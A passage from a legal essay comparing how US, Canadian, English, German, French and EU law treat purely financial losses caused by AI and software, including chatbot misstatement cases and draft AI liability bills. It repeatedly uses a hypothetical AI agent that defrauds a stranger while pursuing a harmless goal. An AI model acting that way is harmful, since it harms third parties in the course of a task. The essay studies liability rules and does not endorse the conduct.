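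Other reformers would curtail the economic loss rule for software more directly. Jim Dempsey, a lawyer who writes on cybersecurity, would impose automatic liability for the worst coding practices and protect developers who follow secure methods. Law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky favor products liability and would make liability waivers unenforceable. Musser objects that these reformers say little about what would limit claims once the rule was gone. Protecting careful developers does not settle whether a careless one must compensate its customers, its customers' customers or everyone who lost money. The objection seems right, because the fear of unlimited liability has always concerned defendants who admit carelessness or are assumed to have been careless.

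Near-privity would leave some victims unable to sue. If a hacker steals shoppers' data through a flaw in a retailer's software, the retailer could sue the developer but the shoppers could not. Musser argues that the retailer's claim would still encourage the developer to be careful, because the breach costs the retailer far more than it costs any one shopper. But the shoppers' combined losses may be larger than the retailer's, and deterring carelessness does not compensate them.

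Musser adds that any limit strong enough to prevent ruinous liability will leave some victims without a remedy. This is true, but in the fraud example, near-privity would deny a remedy to the person the agent cheated. Near-privity and Ramakrishnan's duty protect different people, and a state could adopt both.

Near-privity also does not prevent enormous claims. A developer may sell the same program to millions of customers, and one flaw can harm them all at once, as happened with the CrowdStrike update. Insurers struggle to cover losses that occur simultaneously. Musser concedes this and suggests that courts may also need to limit liability through causation and foreseeability, and that legislatures could experiment with caps on damages. The problem may be worse for AI because many businesses build on models from a few developers.

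### Relying on contract instead

The policy writer Dean Ball would give contracts a larger role. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that the parties to a transaction are best placed to divide foreseeable risks. He accepts that consumers cannot negotiate today's software terms, but thinks AI could change that. Each side's AI system would bargain over a contract for a particular use, and AI actuaries would price the risk. A developer might offer generous protection to a florist but much less to a hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and developers who took part would receive a shield against tort claims.

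Ball thinks customers would get a guaranteed payment instead of the "casino dynamics" of litigation. He does not expect the system to handle catastrophes on its own. He would also require developers to publish basic information about their models so that customers could judge the risks.

A reader of the essay objected that the hard cases involve injured people who have no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for these third parties. But a developer and its customer have little reason to offer them much unless the law requires it, so third parties' compensation would depend largely on the minimum terms.

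His plan may be better than it first appears, though, for strangers who suffer purely financial losses. The economic loss rule already denies most of them a tort claim, so the shield would take little from them, and a compulsory term in their favor would leave them better off. The shield would take much more from people with physical injuries.

### Why calling AI a product is not enough

Many reformers want courts or legislatures to classify AI as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a Florida boy's suicide, a federal court allowed product liability claims against the company behind the chatbots he used. Ramakrishnan notes that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

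*Garcia* concerned a death, so the economic loss rule was not an obstacle. If the chatbot had only cost the boy money, establishing that it was a product would not have been enough, because products liability has its own exclusion for pure economic loss, set out in section 21 of the *Restatement*. A business whose AI system simply performs badly is in much the same position as the trucker in *Seely*.

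Florida now applies the economic loss rule only to products liability, so classifying AI as a product could make a claim for financial loss harder. The family in *Garcia* wanted that classification, but a claimant who had lost only money would have little reason to seek it.

### What the reform texts cover

A legislature can avoid this problem by defining harm to include financial loss. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, does so by covering "financial or reputational injury." It would make developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, among other things, and it defines design to include unexpected behaviors that appear in a system. The victim of the fraudulent agent would therefore have a claim, but would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk.

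The bill does not cap damages or limit claims to customers, and its strict liability provision expressly covers people who never bought anything from the developer. The claimant must show that the defect or carelessness was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning closely enough connected to it. Courts would have to use that requirement to stop claims from spreading. The bill also forbids contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

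It is less clear whether companies could sue. The section that creates the right to sue mentions individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general. But the heading of the section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer," and the bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. If a court read the right to sue narrowly, the existing rule would still apply to a company such as an airline or a bank.

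Other drafts use similar language. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would make developers liable for financial harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* includes financial injury in its definition of harm.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a July 2026 model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. It would declare the most capable models to be products and stop developers from arguing that a model had acted autonomously. It would also void contract terms that waive claims under the bill or make other companies cover a developer's liability. But the bill does not define recoverable harm. It relies on each state's existing product liability law, so it probably adopts that law's exclusion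 of pure economic loss. The bill's findings mention the state's "economic welfare," but a court is unlikely to read that phrase as abolishing an established rule. Adding financial loss to the bill as a recoverable harm would remove the doubt.

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has also left financial loss aside for now. According to the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its new project will focus on bodily injury and property damage, though the institute may consider a broader scope later. The project is meant to guide courts and legislatures while there are still few decisions to restate. The project's web page, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, lists Ramakrishnan as one of the two Reporters, the scholars who lead the work, so his proposal on fraud may be considered if the scope widens.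 Until then, the institute's main statement on financial loss remains its 2020 Restatement.

### Thresholds and caps

Legislators could also allow claims for economic loss but limit their size. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a national cyber strategy, drafted such a law in 2020. As Musser describes it, software vendors would be liable for attacks that exploited a security vulnerability, unless they released a fix within 90 days of learning of the vulnerability. Victims could recover for physical harm and property damage, and for economic losses above $75,000. A vendor would have to pay at most 15 percent of its annual revenue.

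The cap is less protective than it looks, because the text suggests that it applies to each lawsuit separately. Musser gives the example of SolarWinds, whose software was used by 425 of the Fortune 500 companies when hackers compromised it in 2020. If all 425 sued and recovered the maximum, the total would be almost 64 times SolarWinds' annual revenue. A single cap for each incident would avoid this, but the claimants would then have to share a limited sum.

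The Solarium draft would also do little for the people in the AI examples. Few individual fraud victims lose more than $75,000, and fraud that an agent commits without any outside attack does not involve a security breach. Musser notes that even when someone tricks an AI system with misleading input, it is unclear whether they have exploited a "vulnerability," because they may not have bypassed any formal security barrier.

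### Public enforcement

The economic loss rule restricts private tort claims, so it does not prevent regulators from acting. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission have both penalized companies for poor cybersecurity, but Musser points out that these actions do not compensate the victims. The AI LEAD Act would let the U.S. Attorney General seek civil penalties and let both federal and state attorneys general seek damages on behalf of individuals. These damages suits would help people whose losses are too small to justify their own lawsuits.

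## How do England, Canada and the European Union treat the same losses?

### Chatbots that give customers false information

A Canadian airline passenger has recovered a purely financial loss caused by a chatbot. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for flights between Vancouver and Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 in total and applied for the reduced fare. Air Canada refused because it did not accept retroactive applications.

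In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price of the tickets and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. It held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider and he was its customer, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Another page of the website stated the correct policy, but customers had no reason to trust that page over the chatbot. Air Canada also suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

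The tribunal did not discuss pure economic loss, and hardly needed to, because negligent misrepresentation is an established exception to the economic loss rule in Canada. The decision is a weak precedent because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, neither side had a lawyer in charge of its case, and Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced. A deployer that put a clear disclaimer in evidence might do better.

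An American passenger might well have lost, because under section 3 of the *Restatement* careless statements made while negotiating a contract are usually a matter for contract law alone, and the Airline Deregulation Act preempts many state-law claims about fares.

Canadian law gives much less protection to a business further down the supply chain. In *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods* (2020), a meat company recalled its products after a listeria outbreak, and franchisees of a sandwich chain, who had no contract with the company, lost sales. Canada's Supreme Court rejected their claim by five to four, holding that the company had undertaken to supply safe meat for the benefit of the people who ate it, not to protect the franchisees' profits. A shop that loses customers because of a fault in its supplier's AI system would face the same objection.

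A German court has also held a deployer responsible for its chatbot, but on a different legal basis. Aesthetify is a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. In April 2025 its chatbot told a user that both doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had that qualification. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favor on May 12, 2026.

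Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on accurate material. The court considered the chatbot a technical tool over which the company had enough control. It pointed out that Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court also found that the company should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications and tested for wrong answers before launch.

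The claim rested on Germany's Act Against Unfair Competition, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter. No patient received compensation. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the decision as not yet final in June.

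Neither the Canadian nor the German decision made a company strictly liable for damages. Moffatt had to prove carelessness, and the German association sought an injunction, which does not require fault. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) therefore goes too far, as regards damages, when it suggests that the decisions may be early signs of courts making companies "effectively strictly liable" for their chatbots. Under both decisions, a deployer cannot blame the chatbot, but neither addressed whether the chatbot's developer would be liable.

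### England and assumed responsibility

English courts have decided few cases about AI, so the most detailed guide is a statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice that explains how existing law applies to new technology. The taskforce took comments on a draft until February 13, 2026, and published the final text on July 7, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind judges, but in *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find it persuasive and reports that its main positions changed little from the draft.

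According to the draft, as summarized by the law firm HSF Kramer, a claimant whose economic loss is not governed by a contract needs a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility toward them. This is the principle of *Hedley Byrne*. The draft gives the example of an AI system that wrongly predicts a commodity's price and leads a company into a losing trade.

Suppose the company received the forecast from its broker, which had licensed the AI system from a developer. The company could probably sue the broker, either under their contract or because the broker had assumed responsibility for its advice. A claim against the developer would be harder, because the developer would generally have to have known that someone was likely to act on the forecast for a known purpose. A developer that built the system for this broker's clients might know that, even without knowing each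 client's name. The developer of a general-purpose model that the broker had adapted probably would not. HSF Kramer therefore describes the general-purpose developer as much less exposed than the maker of a bespoke product.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that a claim for negligent misstatement also usually requires the false statement to come from a legal person, someone speaking for that person, or someone who adopts the statement. The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to a chatbot's users. A court would more likely attribute the statement to the business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, as Air Canada did. Clear warnings that AI generated the answers and that nobody checked them would reduce that business's risk of liability too.

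Whittaker, a member of the taskforce's expert group, reports in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm. That is a fair account of physical harm, such as when a tool built for radiologists misses a cancer. For purely financial harm in England, the claimant would have to show an assumption of responsibility as well as foreseeability.

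The taskforce suggests that an application developer is more likely to have assumed responsibility, and so to owe a duty, if it has sent out updates to deal with risks. It relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which an alleged victim of cryptocurrency theft sued the developers of the underlying software. The Court of Appeal held only that a duty was arguable. A&O Shearman considers whether this might discourage developers from fixing their products, and concludes that the risk of liability for failing to fix them would probably outweigh that effect.

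In England, the stranger in Ramakrishnan's example, defrauded by an AI agent pursuing a harmless goal, would probably recover nothing from the developer. English law does not treat the agent as a person, so in the taskforce's view the developer cannot be vicariously liable for its acts. Deceit requires a human who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Negligence requires an assumption of responsibility, and the developer has never dealt with the stranger. The taskforce accepts that a developer might be liable for creating a "source of danger," but expects such cases to be rare, especially for general-purpose models. It also acknowledges that courts may need to develop the law to deal with highly autonomous agents.

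The taskforce concludes that English law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. The main case against a new regime for financial losses is that businesses in a supply chain can allocate most of them by contract, and judges can extend negligence case by case when a claim deserves it. A special rule for AI would also treat a bad forecast from a computer differently from the same forecast by an analyst. These are good reasons for caution where the claimant could have negotiated a contract, but the fraud victim could not have done so. Even if English law gives a clear answer to that victim's claim, it may leave them to bear a loss that someone else carelessly caused.

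### The review of English product liability

England may soon change its law on defective products. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for death, injury and damage to private property, but it probably does not cover software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends law reform, proposes extending this liability to software and AI systems. It also proposes compensation for destroyed or corrupted data. Its *Product liability* consultation opened on October 8, 2026 and closes on January 14, 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

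Those changes would settle the question about lost data that divided American judges, at least for product liability. They would not help the company that made a losing trade, because its data is intact and its property is undamaged. None of the commission's key proposals would extend strict liability to pure economic loss.

A separate government review could go further. In its October budget, the government promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A law limited to injury, property and data would probably not cover most of a loss like that. The government has not decided whether it wants new rights to sue, duties on software vendors or both.

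### German and French tort law

EU member states have their own tort laws, which treat pure economic loss differently. In Germany, section 823(1) of the Civil Code makes people liable for carelessly harming another's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right. The section does not list money as such, so a claimant who has lost only money usually has to show that the defendant broke a statute meant to protect people like the claimant, under section 823(2), or caused the loss intentionally and in an immoral way, under section 826.

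German courts have treated severed power cables much as the English court did in *Spartan Steel*. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate a factory for production it lost in a power cut. In 1964 it allowed a poultry farmer's claim for eggs that spoiled when an incubator lost power, because the eggs were property. German courts sometimes soften the rule by extending a contract's protection to an outsider, such as a buyer who relies on a valuation that the seller commissioned.

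French law has no categorical bar on recovery for pure economic loss. Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another to compensate for it, and Article 1241 extends this to negligence. Neither article distinguishes financial loss from property damage. French courts limit claims by requiring the damage to be certain and to result directly from the fault.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, decided the *Bois Rouge* case in 2020. A fire at a power plant on the island of Réunion had shut down a sugar factory, and a second sugar company lost money because it had agreed to process the factory's cane in such an emergency. The court held that a company outside the power company's supply contract can sue in tort over a breach of that contract, if the breach caused its loss. An English or American court would probably have rejected the claim at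 the outset.

French law also has limits that protect developers. One party to a contract generally cannot sue the other in tort for a breach, even for property damage, so a customer like Delta would have to rely on its contract. In 2024 the Cour de cassation held that an outsider who sues over a breach is bound by the contract's limits on liability. A French claimant harmed by a faulty AI system may have a claim against the developer, but a liability cap in the developer's license could reduce the damages.

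### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes software, including AI, a product and imposes strict liability on its manufacturer, but it does not remove these differences. Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* notes that member states have until December 9, 2026 to implement it. The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

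Article 6 of the directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm) and damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work. It also covers "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes." A person who suffers one of these harms can recover the resulting financial losses, known as consequential economic loss. The preamble states that other kinds of damage, such as pure economic loss, "should not by themselves trigger liability."

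Only natural persons can claim. The company with the bad forecast would therefore fail, both because it is a company and because it lost only money. An individual investor who relied on the same forecast would also fail, because the loss was only money. A freelance designer whose AI assistant deleted client files would have lost data, but could not claim for it because the files were for professional use.

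The directive still allows other claims under national law, including claims in contract and negligence. It does not require member states to bar claims for pure economic loss, and a French claimant can still sue under Article 1240 of the Civil Code.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help claimants who had to prove fault. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it would have covered claims by companies as well as individuals, for any kind of loss that national law compensated.

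Under the first, a court could order a developer or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If the defendant refused, the court would presume a breach of the relevant duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

The second was a presumption of causation. Even if a claimant can prove that a developer was careless, it may be impossible to show that the carelessness produced a particular output. The proposal would have let a court presume that link if the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the claimant had proved that the output caused the damage. For AI systems that were not high-risk, the court would also have had to find that the link was excessively difficult to prove. Defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

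The proposal would have changed little for financial losses like the trading company's. A commodity forecasting system would probably not count as high-risk, so the company could not have used the disclosure rule. If it could show that the developer had breached a suitable duty, the presumption might have spared it from explaining how the breach produced the wrong price, but it would still have had to prove that it traded because of the forecast. The proposal's preamble expressly left the types of compensable damage to national law. A German court would therefore have asked which protected right or protective statute was involved, and would probably have dismissed the claim, while a French court could have awarded damages.

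The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on it, warned of a "Wild West" that would benefit large technology companies. Consumer groups also criticized the withdrawal, although they had long thought the proposal too weak because victims would still have to prove fault. They asked the Commission to start work on stricter rules.

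Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the withdrawal by arguing that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, since each member state would have implemented it in its own way. Other supporters thought that companies already had enough to do under the EU's AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive.

Virkkunen was right that claimants in different countries would still have got different results. For pure economic loss, though, that was because the Commission itself chose to leave such losses to national law. Her argument supports a more ambitious law at least as well as it supports having none. Voss's warning is more persuasive for injuries caused by opaque systems, where proof is often the main difficulty, than for financial losses that German law would have excluded anyway.

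### Could other EU laws bring national courts closer together?

EU law can make a national court compensate pure economic loss without a general directive on AI. The clearest example is the German litigation over diesel cars whose software reduced their emissions controls. The buyers had paid too much for their cars but suffered no injury. German courts at first required them to prove intentional, immoral harm. In *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU rules on approving vehicles also protect individual buyers. Three months later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted claims for negligence under section 823(2) of the Civil Code and set damages at 5 to 15 percent of the purchase price.

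Consumer law has had a similar effect. EU law requires member states to give consumers remedies for unfair commercial practices, including compensation. Since 2022, German law has let consumers claim damages when a negligent or intentional unfair practice leads them into a transaction they would otherwise have avoided. A patient who paid for treatment because of Aesthetify's chatbot could therefore have a claim for damages, even though the Hamm case produced only an injunction. The EU's data protection regulation also gives people a right to compensation for financial loss caused by unlawful handling of their personal data. Victims of a data breach in Europe thus avoid the economic loss rule, which defeats many American claims, but the regulation targets organizations that process the data, not necessarily the companies that wrote their software.

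These examples depend on an EU rule that protects the claimant's financial interests. The AI Act creates no general right to damages, and its stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so a German court might treat some of its rules for high-risk systems as protecting a loan applicant wrongly rejected by a careless lender's AI system. That argument is plausible but unsettled. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case about defective breast implants, the Court of Justice held that EU safety rules can protect patients while leaving the conditions of liability to national law.

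The trading company has no comparable EU rule to rely on. It is not a consumer, the forecast did not involve personal data, and the AI Act does not list commodity forecasting as high-risk. Its claim against the developer would still depend mainly on whether it could sue in Germany or in France.
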